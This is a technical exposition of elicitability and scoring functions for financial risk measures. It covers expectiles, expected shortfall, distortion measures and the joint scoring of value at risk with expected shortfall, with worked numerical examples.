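### Ziegel's proof

Ziegel's proof applies directly to coherent measures and needs neither an identification function nor a smooth score. It rests on a theorem that Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001. Let A_q(X) be the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases, so that A₁ is the mean and A₀ is the worst case. Every law-invariant coherent risk measure of bounded losses has the form

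ρ(X) = sup ∫ A_q(X) m(dq), with m running over a set M of probability measures on the numbers from 0 to 1.

Each m describes a way of weighting the possible losses. A_q weights the worst fraction q of losses equally and gives the rest no weight, so a mixture of such averages never gives a milder loss more weight than a more severe one. The risk is the highest of these weighted averages over all m in M.

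Now consider a loss with two outcomes, the larger one having probability p. Its risk is

π(p) · (larger outcome) + (1 − π(p)) · (smaller outcome),

where π(p) is the greatest weight that any permitted weighting gives to the worst fraction p of cases. The set M can be chosen closed, so some weighting m_p attains this maximum. The weight π(p) is at least p, because the worst cases never count for less than their share. If π(p) were 1 for every p, ρ would be the worst case. Ziegel shows that in all other cases with convex level sets, π(p) is below 1 for every p below 1.

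Convex level sets enter through one mixture. Fix a probability q, and let a loss be 2 − π(q) with probability q and 1 − π(q) otherwise. Its risk works out to exactly 1, the same as for a certain loss of 1. Draw from the two-outcome loss with probability v and take the certain loss otherwise. The mixture must again have risk 1, so no permitted weighting may give it an average above 1. This means that, for every m in M,

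(1 − π(q)) · (weight on the worst fraction vq) ≤ π(q) · (weight on the best fraction v(1 − q)).

We apply this inequality to m_q, which puts weight π(q) on the worst fraction q. Since the weights never increase from worst to best, m_q puts at least vπ(q) on the worst fraction vq and at most v(1 − π(q)) on the best fraction v(1 − q). The left side is then at least vπ(q)(1 − π(q)) and the right side is at most that, so both sides must equal vπ(q)(1 − π(q)) for every v. This happens only if m_q weights the worst fraction q evenly and the remaining cases evenly.

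Next, apply the inequality for q to the weighting m_p of a different probability p. For small v, it becomes

[π(p)/(1 − π(p))] · [(1 − p)/p] ≤ [π(q)/(1 − π(q))] · [(1 − q)/q].

Exchanging p and q gives the reverse inequality, so both sides equal a constant K, which is at least 1. In other words,

π(p)/(1 − π(p)) = K · p/(1 − p).

The risk of any two-outcome loss is therefore its expected value after the odds of the worse outcome are multiplied by K. With K = 4, odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, so a loss equally likely to be 1 or 4 has risk 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 4 = 3.4.

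It remains to extend this from two outcomes to all bounded losses. Letting v shrink to zero in the inequality shows that no weighting in M gives the most severe losses more than K times the weight of the mildest. Take any loss X and let r solve

K E[(X − r)⁺] = E[(r − X)⁺].

A weighting with ratio at most K cannot raise the average above r, because it weights the excess over r at most K times as heavily as the shortfall below r. The average equals r when the weighting gives K times as much weight to every outcome above r as to every outcome below. This is m_p with p = P(X > r) if X has a continuous distribution, and Ziegel handles other distributions by direct calculation. So ρ(X) = r, which is the expectile at level τ = K/(1 + K).

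Ziegel states the theorem for distributions with two outcomes, but the mixture in the proof has three. On two-outcome losses alone, every coherent measure has convex level sets. Two such distributions with the same risk can have a two-outcome mixture only if both take their values from the same pair of outcomes, and then the mixture has the same risk because π never decreases. The theorem therefore needs a class that also contains three-outcome losses, which is still a very small class.

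The proof also shows why measures built from a single fixed weighting, such as expected shortfall, have no scoring function. Unless K = 1, the set M must contain a different weighting m_p for every p.

### Objections to expectiles

A 99 per cent value at risk is easy to interpret, since losses exceed it on 1 per cent of days. Expectiles are less obvious, and *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022) cites a continuing discussion of how to interpret them. One interpretation uses the surplus-to-deficit ratio. Another comes from decision theory, where the property of having convex level sets is called betweenness and is a weaker substitute for the independence axiom of expected utility.

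In 1991 Faruk Gul proposed a theory in which people judge each outcome against the value they placed on the gamble beforehand, and feel disappointment more strongly than elation. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show that this value is an expectile of the utility. At this value, expected elation is 1 + β times expected disappointment, where β measures aversion to disappointment. For losses, 1 + β equals τ/(1 − τ), so τ = 0.8 corresponds to β = 3.

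They also characterise these preferences by axioms that do not mention forecasts or scoring functions. Two of the axioms are standard, and they call the third disappointment hedging. Suppose that a decision-maker is indifferent between X and Y, and that W disappoints in exactly the same states as X. Then she never prefers an even combination of W and X to an even combination of W and Y, because W does not hedge X. For example, the portfolios that lose 3, 1, 4 and 1, 3, 4 both exceed their 0.8-expectile only in the third scenario, and merging them does not reduce the total risk. If we replace the second portfolio with one that loses 4, 1, 3, the bad scenarios differ and the combined risk falls from 6.67 to 6.44.

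The axioms also give a way to measure β that lets τ be interpreted as a probability. β is determined by the probability of winning at which a bet is worth exactly the midpoint between its two prizes. For losses, this probability of the better outcome is τ. For example, a loss that is 1 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2 has a 0.8-expectile of 2.5, halfway between the outcomes. The objection about interpretation therefore has a good answer, though fewer risk managers will know it than know what value at risk means.

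A more serious objection, which Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) raise in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, is that expectiles above the mean are not comonotonically additive. Two losses are comonotonic if both are non-decreasing functions of one common factor. Neither loss then offsets the other, so many people think that merging them should not reduce the required capital. Suppose that, in three equally likely scenarios, one position loses 0, 0 and 1 and another loses 0, 1 and 1. Their 0.8-expectiles are 0.667 and 0.889, for a total of 1.556. The merged position loses 0, 1 and 2, and its 0.8-expectile is only 1.5.

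The reduction occurs because the second position alone exceeds its expectile in two scenarios, which both count fourfold, while the merged portfolio exceeds its expectile only in the last scenario. Emmer and colleagues' formula for each position's contribution to the total gives 0.667 for the first position and 0.833 for the second. They warn that expectiles can hide a lack of diversification when dependence is strong but not linear. When dependence is perfectly linear, the positions' expectiles add up to the portfolio's.

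No other coherent measure avoids this problem. A comonotonically additive coherent measure uses a fixed weighting of the ranked losses, and by Ziegel's theorem the only one with a scoring function is the mean. A regulator who wants a coherent measure other than the mean must therefore give up either comonotonic additivity or a scoring function for the measure on its own. Emmer and colleagues prefer to keep expected shortfall and do not see enough evidence to replace it everywhere with expectiles.

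At the levels regulators usually choose, expectiles also lie less far into the tail than quantiles. For a normally distributed loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 99 per cent value at risk is 2.33, while the 0.99-expectile is only 1.72, roughly the 95.7 per cent value at risk. Nolde and Ziegel report that matching the 99 per cent value at risk requires τ = 0.99855. The expected surplus must then be almost 690 times the expected uncovered loss.

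This comparison depends on the tail of the distribution. Suppose the probability of a loss above x falls roughly like x to the power −a, with a above 1 so that the mean exists. The formula in *Asymptotic Properties of Generalized Shortfall Risk Measures for Heavy-tailed Risks* implies that, as τ approaches 1, the ratio of the expectile to the value at risk at the same level tends to (a − 1) to the power −1/a. This limit is about 0.79 for a = 3, exactly 1 for a = 2, and above 1 when a is below 2. For Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, a short calculation shows that the two measures are equal at every level.

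A regulator can therefore raise τ to obtain as much capital as desired, but no single level reproduces value at risk for all distributions. By the same formula, a level calibrated to the 99 per cent value at risk of a normal loss would require, for a loss with a = 3, about one and a half times that loss's own 99 per cent value at risk. Those who want capital to respond to heavy tails may see this as an advantage. A drawback is that an expectile depends on the whole distribution, even at a high level. If a bank's best days become more profitable, its expectile falls even if its large losses do not change, whereas value at risk and expected shortfall at the usual levels stay the same.

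### Averages of expectiles

Since each expectile with τ ≥ ½ is coherent, so is any weighted average of them. Cascos and Tarsia (2026), in *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality*, study such averages,

ρ(X) = ∫ e_τ(X) ν(dτ),

where e_τ(X) is the τ-expectile and ν is a probability measure over the levels. Such a measure is always law-invariant and homogeneous when it is finite, and it is coherent if ν puts all its weight on levels from ½ to 1. An earlier example, from *Dual Representation of Expectile based Expected Shortfall and Its Properties* (2019), averages the expectiles over all levels above a given one, just as expected shortfall averages values at risk. For the loss of 1 or 4, the τ-expectile is 1 + 3τ, so the average over levels above 0.8 is 3.7.

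An average of coherent risk measures is coherent but usually not elicitable. For example, the average of the mean and the 0.8-expectile is 2.95 for the loss of 1 or 4. If this average had a scoring function, it would have to multiply the odds of the worse outcome by the same factor K for every two-outcome loss. When the worse outcome has probability ½, its weight is 0.65, which corresponds to a factor of 1.86. When the probability is one tenth, the weight is 0.204 and the factor is 2.30. These factors differ, so the average is not an expectile, and by Ziegel's theorem no scoring function elicits it on a class that contains all losses with up to three outcomes. A supervisor could still use this measure by asking the bank to report the mean and the 0.8-expectile separately, scoring each with its own function, and computing the average from the two reports.

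## Expected shortfall and standard deviation: homogeneous measures with no scoring function

Banks use expected shortfall and the standard deviation every day. Both are law-invariant and positively homogeneous, and expected shortfall is also coherent. Neither has convex level sets, so no scoring function elicits either of them on any realistic class of distributions.

### Two equal risks whose mixture is riskier

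Expected shortfall at level α is the average of the value at risk over all higher levels:

ES_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from α to 1.

Expected shortfall at level 1/2 is the average loss in the worst half of cases. A sure loss of 1 has expected shortfall 1. So does a loss of 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, because its worst half consists of equal parts of 2 and 0. If a fair coin decides which of these two losses applies, the resulting loss is 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8. A quarter of its worst half is 2 and the rest is 1, so its expected shortfall is 1.25.

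The level sets are therefore not convex, so expected shortfall has no scoring function on any class that contains these three distributions. Gneiting gives such an example for every level and notes that replacing the fixed amounts with narrow densities extends the result to continuous losses.

Ziegel credits the observation about level sets to Weber (2006), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, and the conclusion about scoring functions to Gneiting. Weber studied how capital requirements should change as information arrives. He required that a position sure to be acceptable tomorrow be acceptable today. Expected shortfall violates this condition. If the coin is tossed tomorrow, capital of 1 will suffice whichever way it lands, but today the requirement is 1.25.

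A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev explains where the extra 0.25 comes from:

ES_α(X) = min over v of { v + E[(X − v)⁺]/(1 − α) },

where the minimum is at v = VaR_α(X). For a fixed v, the expression in braces is an expected value, so under a mixture it is the weighted average of its values under the components. But the best v is 1 for the certain loss and 0 for the bet, and the mixture has to use a single v for both. Its expected shortfall is therefore higher than the average of the two. If two distributions have the same value at risk, the same v is best for both and the expected shortfall of the mixture is exactly the average. The level sets thus fail to be convex only because distributions with the same expected shortfall can have different values at risk.

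### Distortion measures

Expected shortfall belongs to a large family called distortion risk measures. For a non-negative loss they have the form

ρ(X) = ∫ π(P(X > x)) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity,

and cash additivity extends them to losses that can be negative. The function π increases from π(0) = 0 to π(1) = 1, and π(p) is the risk of losing 1 with probability p. All these measures are law-invariant, monotone, positively homogeneous and comonotonically additive. If π is concave, a more severe loss never has less weight than a milder one, and the measure is coherent. Such measures are called spectral.

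| Measure | π(p) for p between 0 and 1 | Convex level sets | Scoring function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | Yes | Yes |
| Value at risk at level α | 1 if p > 1 − α, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes, where the quantile is unique |
| Weighted average of the largest and smallest possible loss | A constant | Yes | No |
| Expected shortfall at level α | p/(1 − α), but at most 1 | No | No |
| Expected value of the larger of two independent draws | 2p − p² | No | No |

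One mixture excludes most choices of π. Losing 1 with probability p has risk π(p), and so does a certain loss of π(p). Take the bet with probability v and the certain loss otherwise. If the level sets are convex, the mixture also has risk π(p), which works out to

(1 − π(p)) · π(vp) = π(p) · (1 − π(1 − v(1 − p))).

Suppose that π has finite slopes a at 0 and b at 1. Dividing by v and letting v shrink to zero gives

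(1 − π(p)) · p · a = π(p) · (1 − p) · b.

If a is positive and b is zero, as for expected shortfall, π(p) would have to be 1 for every positive p, which is incompatible with a finite slope at 0. The case where a is zero and b is positive fails in the same way. If both slopes are positive, the odds π(p)/(1 − π(p)) equal a/b times p/(1 − p), as they do for expectiles. The first equation then holds for every v only if a = b, so π(p) = p and the measure is the mean. If both slopes are zero, as for quantiles, the calculation excludes nothing.

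Wang and Wei (2020), in *Risk Functionals with Convex Level Sets*, give the complete answer without assuming slopes. On a convex class that contains all distributions with up to three outcomes, only the first three rows of the table have convex level sets. (Where a quantile is not unique, it can be any fixed weighted average of the interval's endpoints.) The result also holds on bounded losses with densities. They credit the increasing case to Kou and Peng and to Wang and Ziegel (2015), and prove that allowing π to decrease in places adds only multiples of the same measures.

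Only the mean and the quantiles also have scoring functions. Kou and Peng (2014) derive this in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* from axioms about choice under uncertainty. Their main axiom is that when three losses rise and fall together, combining each of the first two with the third must not change which is less risky.

Ziegel's theorem on coherent measures implies that the mean is the only spectral measure with a scoring function. She also shows that the maximum of finitely many spectral measures has no scoring function unless it always equals the mean. A supervisor who computes several weighted averages of the losses and keeps the most cautious one is using such a maximum.

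### The largest possible loss

The worst-case loss is coherent and has convex level sets, but it has no scoring function. Ziegel proves this by letting the probability of the worst outcome shrink to zero. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, by Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb, contains a more general argument that also covers weighted averages of the largest and smallest possible loss.

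Suppose two distributions F and G have different values s and t, and every mixture of them has the value s or t. If a score is strictly consistent, the expected score of the forecast s minus that of t is negative under F and positive under G. This difference changes linearly with the mixing probability, so it is zero at some mixture. The two forecasts tie at that mixture although one of them is the true value, which contradicts strict consistency.

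Let F be a sure loss of 1 and G a loss of 1 or 4 with equal probability. The worst-case loss is 1 under F and 4 under G and every mixture of the two. A measure that puts weight c on the largest possible loss and the rest on the smallest equals 1 under F and 1 + 3c under G and every mixture. The same theorem excludes any measure with finitely many possible values, such as a risk rating with five grades.

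The variance is not elicitable by itself, but one can compute it from the mean and the expected square, which are both elicitable. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, if losses have no common upper limit, no finite list of elicitable numbers determines the worst case, provided the list changes continuously as one distribution is mixed into another and its possible values fill some region. Adding a tiny probability of a huge loss can raise the worst case by any amount while barely changing such a list.

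Reporting the entire distribution doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster reports the true distribution with a share λ of some other distribution mixed in. Under any score that rewards the true distribution on average, her expected penalty rises by at most a fixed number times λ/(1 − λ). With a small λ, she can therefore misstate the worst case by a factor of a thousand while barely raising her expected penalty.

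### Standard deviation and other measures of spread

A deviation measure is zero for every constant and positive for every other loss. So the mixture of two constants that rules out a scoring function for the variance also rules one out for the standard deviation and every other deviation measure. Wang and Wei's examples include the mean absolute deviation from the median, the Gini deviation (half the expected distance between two independent draws) and the range.

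The level sets of the mean plus standard deviation aren't convex either. A loss of 1 or 0 with equal probability has mean ½ and standard deviation ½, which add up to 1, as they do for a certain loss of 1. An equal mixture of the two distributions gives a loss of 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, and its mean plus standard deviation is about 1.18.

The standard deviation, like the variance, becomes elicitable if the mean is fixed at zero. It then equals the root mean square, an Orlicz premium elicited by the score log r + x²/(2r²), among others. This works well for daily returns. If the mean is 0.05 per cent and the standard deviation is 1 per cent, the expected score is lowest at a forecast of 1.001 per cent. The error is larger over a year. With a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the expected score is lowest at 22.4 per cent.

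Another way is to let the score depend on several independent observations. Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, trace this idea to a 2017 paper by Casalaina-Martin and colleagues. The variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, so the penalty

S(r, x₁, x₂) = (2r − (x₁ − x₂)²)²

elicits the variance if fourth moments are finite. Replacing r by r² gives a score for the standard deviation. If the loss is 1 or 4 with equal probability, the squared difference is 0 or 9 with equal probability. The expected score is then smallest at 2r² = 4.5, that is, at r = 1.5.

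For the Gini deviation, the penalty r² − r|x₁ − x₂| requires only a finite mean. In the same example, its expected value is r² − 1.5r, which is smallest at r = 0.75. Multiplying r, x₁ and x₂ by c multiplies the penalty by c², so changing the currency doesn't change the rankings.

The level-set argument does not apply to these scores because the two draws can come from different components of a mixture. If a coin toss decides between a certain loss of 1 and a certain loss of 4, two independent draws differ half of the time, although two draws from either component alone would always be equal.

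Han and colleagues extend the Gini deviation to n draws by taking the expected gap between the largest and smallest, divided by n. They prove that n observations suffice to elicit this measure and every distortion measure whose π is a polynomial of degree n or less. One example is the expected value of the larger of two draws, which is 3.25 for the loss of 1 or 4. It is coherent, and the penalty (r − max(x₁, x₂))² elicits it if the loss has a finite variance. The theorem doesn't apply to expected shortfall, because its π has a kink and so is not a polynomial.

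The obstacle in finance is a lack of repeated observations. A bank observes one loss per day, and tomorrow's distribution may differ from today's, so the bank rarely gets a second independent draw from the same distribution. Han and colleagues apply their measures to income and wealth, where one can sample the same population as many times as needed.

### When the class of distributions is narrow

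All these negative results require a class with enough mixtures. On a smaller class, expected shortfall can be elicitable. For example, if losses are exponential with mean m, so that P(X > x) = e^(−x/m), the value at risk at the 97.5 per cent level is m log 40, or about 3.69m. The excess of an exponential loss over any threshold also has mean m, so the expected shortfall is about 4.69m. This is a fixed multiple of the mean, so the penalty (r/4.69 − x)² elicits it. Gneiting states the general rule, which he credits to Osband, that any one-to-one transformation of an elicitable functional is elicitable. To score a forecast of the transformed functional, one undoes the transformation and then applies the original functional's score.

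For exponential losses, the 97.5 per cent expected shortfall equals the value at risk at the 99.08 per cent level, so the pinball loss at that level elicits both. The same approach works for normal distributions with any mean and variance. Their 97.5 per cent expected shortfall is the mean plus 2.34 standard deviations, which is the value at risk at the 99.03 per cent level.

The standard deviation is not elicitable on the class of all normal distributions. Suppose some scoring function were strictly consistent for it. The forecast 1 would then have a lower expected score than the forecast 2 under every normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whatever its mean. If the mean is itself drawn from a normal distribution with variance 3, the loss is normal with variance 1 + 3 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2. The forecast 1 would still have the lower expected score, because it does for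 every value of the mean, but strict consistency requires the forecast 2 to have the lower one.

A score that elicits expected shortfall only for a narrow class of distributions can favour the wrong forecast outside that class. The squared error designed for exponential losses and the pinball loss at the 99.08 per cent level both elicit the 97.5 per cent expected shortfall if losses are exponential. A loss of 100 with probability 1 per cent and 0 otherwise has a mean of 1 and an expected shortfall of 40, but a forecast of 4.69 minimises its expected squared error and a forecast of 100 minimises its expected pinball loss. A supervisor who uses either score for other losses is grading forecasts of a multiple of the mean or of a quantile.

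### Does this disqualify expected shortfall?

Gneiting thought his result cast doubt on expected shortfall as a measure for forecasting risk. He wrote that without a consistent score, it was unclear how to compare forecasts of expected shortfall, and he suggested that this partly explained why there was little work on evaluating them. The question soon became practical, because in 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, was considering a move from value at risk to expected shortfall.

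Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that the objection confuses choosing between models, which is what a scoring function is for, with validating a single model, which is what a supervisor usually wants to do. Supervisors validate even value at risk without a scoring function, by counting the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast. Ziegel had already conceded that a single procedure for expected shortfall can be tested, but held that the test statistics shouldn't be used to rank procedures.

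The reply is right about validation, but validating expected shortfall is harder than it implies. Counting exceedances works because value at risk has an identification function for continuous losses. Expected shortfall has none, since identifiability also requires convex level sets. A test of expected shortfall therefore needs more than the expected shortfall forecasts and the losses, such as the bank's value at risk or its whole predicted distribution. Supervisors also do sometimes have to choose between models.

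Emmer and colleagues defend expected shortfall by arguing that it can be checked in two steps, first the value at risk v and then, taking v as given, the expected shortfall. Among distributions with the same v, expected shortfall is the mean of v + (X − v)⁺/(1 − α), so squared error on this transformed loss elicits it. They call this property conditional elicitability.

The second step uses the value at risk v from the first. The true value at risk minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so a wrong v can only raise the forecast that scores best in the second step, which makes an overstated expected shortfall look accurate. For example, if the loss is 2 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise, the correct v at level ½ is 0 and the expected shortfall is 1. With v = 1, the forecast that scores best is 1.5.

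Kou and Peng prefer to replace expected shortfall with median shortfall, the median of the same tail. At the 97.5 per cent level, median shortfall is the value at risk at 98.75 per cent, so it has scoring functions. It is open to the complaint that a quantile does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it, but they answer that expected shortfall can obscure this too. For example, within the tail, an extra loss of 10 with probability one tenth and an extra loss of 1,000 with probability one thousandth each add 1 to expected shortfall.

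This answer is only partly convincing. If the extra loss grows from 10 to 1,000 while its probability stays at one tenth, expected shortfall rises by 99, but median shortfall may not change. Like any value at risk, median shortfall can also penalise diversification.

The case against expected shortfall is strong if a bank reports only that number, but much weaker if the bank also reports its value at risk, which it normally computes anyway. Acerbi and Székely had a partial result on scoring the two numbers together, and Fissler and Ziegel then proved that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions.

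## Value at risk and expected shortfall scored together

No scoring function elicits expected shortfall alone, because its level sets are not convex. In the earlier example at level ½, a sure loss of 1 and a loss of 2 with probability ¼ both have an expected shortfall of 1, but their values at risk are 1 and 0. When value at risk and expected shortfall are reported together, the two losses have different values, (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the condition on level sets no longer applies to their mixture.

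### A score for the pair

The formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev leads directly to a score. For a level α, define

L(v, x) = v + (x − v)⁺/(1 − α).

Expected shortfall is the smallest expected value of L(v, X) over all v, and value at risk is the v that attains it. The pinball loss equals (1 − α)(L(v, x) − x), so expected shortfall exceeds the mean of X by 1/(1 − α) times the smallest expected pinball loss over all v.

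Suppose a loss X is 4 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise, and take α = ½. The expected value of L(v, X) is 3.5 − v for v up to 1 and 2 + v/2 for v between 1 and 4. It is lowest at v = 1, which is the value at risk. The minimum value, 2.5, is the expected shortfall, since the worst half of cases consists of equal parts of 1 and 4.

Let r₁ be the forecast of value at risk and r₂ the forecast of expected shortfall. Choose a strictly increasing and strictly concave function K, and set

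S(r₁, r₂, x) = K(r₂) + K′(r₂)(L(r₁, x) − r₂).

The proof of strict consistency has two steps. For any fixed r₂, the slope K′(r₂) is positive, so the expected score is lowest when E[L(r₁, X)] is lowest, which happens when r₁ is the value at risk. That lowest value is the expected shortfall e, so the expected score becomes K(r₂) + K′(r₂)(e − r₂), which is the height at e of the tangent to K at r₂. Because K is strictly concave, its tangents lie above its graph except where they touch it, so this height is smallest at r₂ = e.

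Unlike the two-step check that Emmer, Kratz and Tasche proposed, this score also penalises a wrong value at risk. In the example, if the forecast of value at risk is 2, the best forecast of expected shortfall is 3 under either method. But under the joint score, the pair (2, 3) has expected score K(3), which is higher than the K(2.5) of the true pair (1, 2.5).

Adding a consistent score for value at risk preserves strict consistency. This gives the full family,

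S(r₁, r₂, x) = K(r₂) + K′(r₂)(L(r₁, x) − r₂) + (1{x ≤ r₁} − α)(G(r₁) − G(x)),

where G never decreases and may be zero. Fissler and Ziegel proved that these scores are strictly consistent on distributions with a finite mean and a unique α-quantile, provided the expected values exist. Under regularity conditions, they are the only strictly consistent scores for the pair, up to equivalence.

If the quantile is not unique, the score still determines expected shortfall. Suppose the loss is 1 or 4 with equal probability and α = ½. Then E[L(v, X)] = 4 for every v from 1 to 4. With G = 0, every r₁ in this range is optimal, but the only optimal r₂ is 4.

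The same construction works for the mean and variance, because the variance is the smallest expected squared error, attained at the mean. Replacing L(r₁, x) with (x − r₁)² and choosing K = log gives log r₂ + (x − r₁)²/r₂ − 1. Up to a constant and a factor of 2, this is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with mean r₁ and variance r₂, which statisticians have long used to fit the two together.

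The mean and variance are also a one-to-one transformation of two elicitable numbers, E[X] and E[X²]. Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash conjectured that a non-elicitable number can belong to an elicitable list only through such a transformation, but value at risk and expected shortfall are a counterexample.

### Osband's principle for vectors

The pair also has an identification function, with two components:

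- V₁ = 1{x ≤ r₁} − α;
- V₂ = r₂ − L(r₁, x).

For a continuous loss with a finite mean and a unique α-quantile, the expected value of V₁ is zero only if r₁ is the value at risk. When r₁ is the value at risk, the expected value of V₂ is zero only if r₂ is the expected shortfall.

For a single number, the identification function is unique up to a factor h(r). For a pair, one can also mix the components, so the factor becomes an invertible matrix that depends on both forecasts. For example, Fissler and Ziegel's second component, with signs adapted to losses, is r₂ − 1{x > r₁}x/(1 − α), which equals V₂ + r₁V₁/(1 − α).

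The same matrix appears in Osband's principle. Fix r₁ and r₂. Under any distribution that gives both V₁ and V₂ an expected value of zero, this pair of forecasts is the true one, so both partial derivatives of the expected score are zero. If the class of distributions is convex and rich enough, linear algebra then implies that each derivative is a combination of the two expected values:

- ∂E[S]/∂r₁ = h₁₁E[V₁] + h₁₂E[V₂];
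- ∂E[S]/∂r₂ = h₂₁E[V₁] + h₂₂E[V₂].

The four entries are functions of r₁ and r₂, but one cannot choose them freely. Differentiating the first line with respect to r₂ must give the same result as differentiating the second with respect to r₁, for every distribution. At the true values, this condition reduces to

h₁₂ = f(r₁)h₂₁,

where f is the density of the loss. Distributions with the same value at risk and expected shortfall can have different densities at the value at risk, so h₁₂ and h₂₁ must both be zero. Applying the condition at other forecasts then shows that h₂₂ depends only on r₂ and that ∂h₁₁/∂r₂ = −h₂₂/(1 − α). The solution is

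h₂₂ = −K″(r₂) and h₁₁ = G′(r₁) + K′(r₂)/(1 − α),

which are the weights of the family above. Four functions of two variables have thus become two functions of one variable.

The true pair can be the minimum only if neither weight is negative, so K must be concave. The condition on h₁₁ is why K can be taken as increasing. As r₂ grows with r₁ fixed, K′(r₂) falls to a finite limit a, since h₁₁ would otherwise become negative. A linear term ar₂ in K contributes aL(r₁, x) to the score, which is a multiple of the pinball loss plus a term in x. Moving this term from K to G therefore changes no rankings and makes both functions increasing.

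By the same argument, every smooth, strictly consistent score for two values at risk at different levels is a sum of two separate quantile scores. Osband stated in his thesis that a score for any list containing a quantile must split in this way. The scores for value at risk and expected shortfall disprove this, because they always include the term K′(r₂)L(r₁, x), which depends on both forecasts.

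### Identifiable pairs without a scoring function

For a single forecast, multiplying the identification function by any positive weight and integrating gives a score. When there are two forecasts, the weighted functions must also be the partial derivatives of the same score, and sometimes no weights achieve this.

Suppose that a bank reports a positive value at risk r₁ and the probability r₂ that the loss exceeds twice that amount. The pair is identifiable for continuous losses, with r₂ − 1{x > 2r₁} as the second component. At the true values, equality of the mixed derivatives now requires

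h₁₂ = f(r₁)h₂₁ + 2f(2r₁)h₂₂.

Distributions that agree on both reported numbers can still have different densities at r₁ and 2r₁, so h₁₂, h₂₁ and h₂₂ are all zero and the expected score does not depend on r₂. Therefore no smooth score can elicit this pair, even though each component is easy to check once the other is known.

Expected shortfall does not have this problem because value at risk minimises E[L(r₁, X)]. The derivative of this expected value with respect to r₁ is therefore zero when r₁ equals the true value at risk, so the extra term that causes the problem in the other example disappears.

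Even if suitable weights exist, the true pair might be only a local minimum of the expected score. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely did not rule this out for value at risk and expected shortfall. They used the score with K(r) = −r²/2 and G(r) = Wr²/(2(1 − α)), where W is a constant, and showed only that the expected score has zero slope and positive curvature at the true pair. Fissler and Ziegel proved that no forecast with r₂ < Wr₁ has a lower expected score. Beyond that boundary, h₁₁ is negative, so moving r₁ further from the true value at risk lowers the expected score.

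The constant W must exceed the ratio of expected shortfall to value at risk. At the 97.5 per cent level, this ratio is about 1.19 for a normal loss with mean zero. For a loss with P(X > x) = x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1, the ratio is 3 at every level. Nolde and Ziegel object that nobody can say in general which W is large enough, and they prefer scores without this restriction.

### Homogeneous scores for positive forecasts

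Value at risk and expected shortfall both scale with the loss, so a change of currency should not change how a score ranks forecasts of the pair. Suppose that r₂ is positive and that score differences are homogeneous of degree b. Since L(cr₁, cx) = cL(r₁, x), differentiating with respect to r₂ gives

K″(cr₂) = cᵇ⁻²K″(r₂).

So K″ is a negative multiple of r₂ᵇ⁻². For b ≥ 1, the slope K′ falls without limit as r₂ grows, which violates the condition on h₁₁. Every degree below 1 is possible. Acerbi and Székely's score can have degree 2 only because it restricts r₂ to less than Wr₁.

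| Degree | K(r₂) | Score with G = 0 | G that can be added if r₁ > 0, with d ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | √r₂ | (L(r₁, x) + r₂)/(2√r₂) | d√r₁ |
| 0 | log r₂ | log r₂ + L(r₁, x)/r₂ − 1 | d log r₁ |
| −1 | −1/r₂ | L(r₁, x)/r₂² − 2/r₂ | −d/r₁ |

The score of degree 0 resembles QLIKE, log r + x/r, with L(r₁, x) in place of the outcome. Multiplied by 1 − α, it becomes the version that Nolde and Ziegel use:

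1{x > r₁}(x − r₁)/r₂ + (1 − α)(r₁/r₂ − 1 + log r₂).

The degree does not determine the score for the pair up to equivalence, as it did for a single positive forecast, because one can add any positive multiple of a quantile score of the same degree. Suppose the loss is 4 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise, so the true pair at level ½ is (1, 2.5). Forecaster A reports (1, 1.5), understating only the expected shortfall, and forecaster B reports (1.5, 2.5), overstating only the value at risk.

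| Score of degree 0 | A: (1, 1.5) | B: (1.5, 2.5) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 0 | 1.072 | 1.016 | B |
| G = log | 1.245 | 1.291 | A |

Both scores are strictly consistent, and neither ranking depends on the currency. The constant d determines how much an error in value at risk counts relative to one in expected shortfall, and homogeneity does not determine its value. A supervisor who wants to focus on expected shortfall might choose d = 0, but even then the value at risk forecast r₁ affects the score through L.

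If r₁ can be negative, fewer quantile scores are available. Nolde and Ziegel show that degrees between 0 and 1 still allow powers of |r₁|, with separate constants for positive and negative r₁. At degree 0, G can only be a step at zero, which adds a penalty when the forecast and the outcome have different signs. For negative degrees, G must be constant, so the degree does determine the score.

### Adding cash to both forecasts

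Both measures are cash-additive as well. If adding the same amount to r₁, r₂ and x must not change any ranking, K″ has to be constant. The corresponding weight on value at risk is, up to a positive factor,

h₁₁ = r₁ − r₂ + c,

for some constant c. This is positive only if expected shortfall exceeds value at risk by less than c. In their work on order-sensitivity, Fissler and Ziegel accordingly find that such scores exist only on restricted classes of distributions, which may not be natural in risk management.

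The restriction caps the gap between expected shortfall and value at risk at c, a fixed amount of money. At the 97.5 per cent level, this gap is 0.378 standard deviations for a normal loss, so setting c to one million would exclude normal losses with a standard deviation above about 2.6 million. Since rescaling a loss also rescales the gap, no choice of c works for a class of continuous losses that contains every multiple of its members. By contrast, the pinball loss for value at risk alone respects both shifts and changes of unit.

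### Estimating the pair from data

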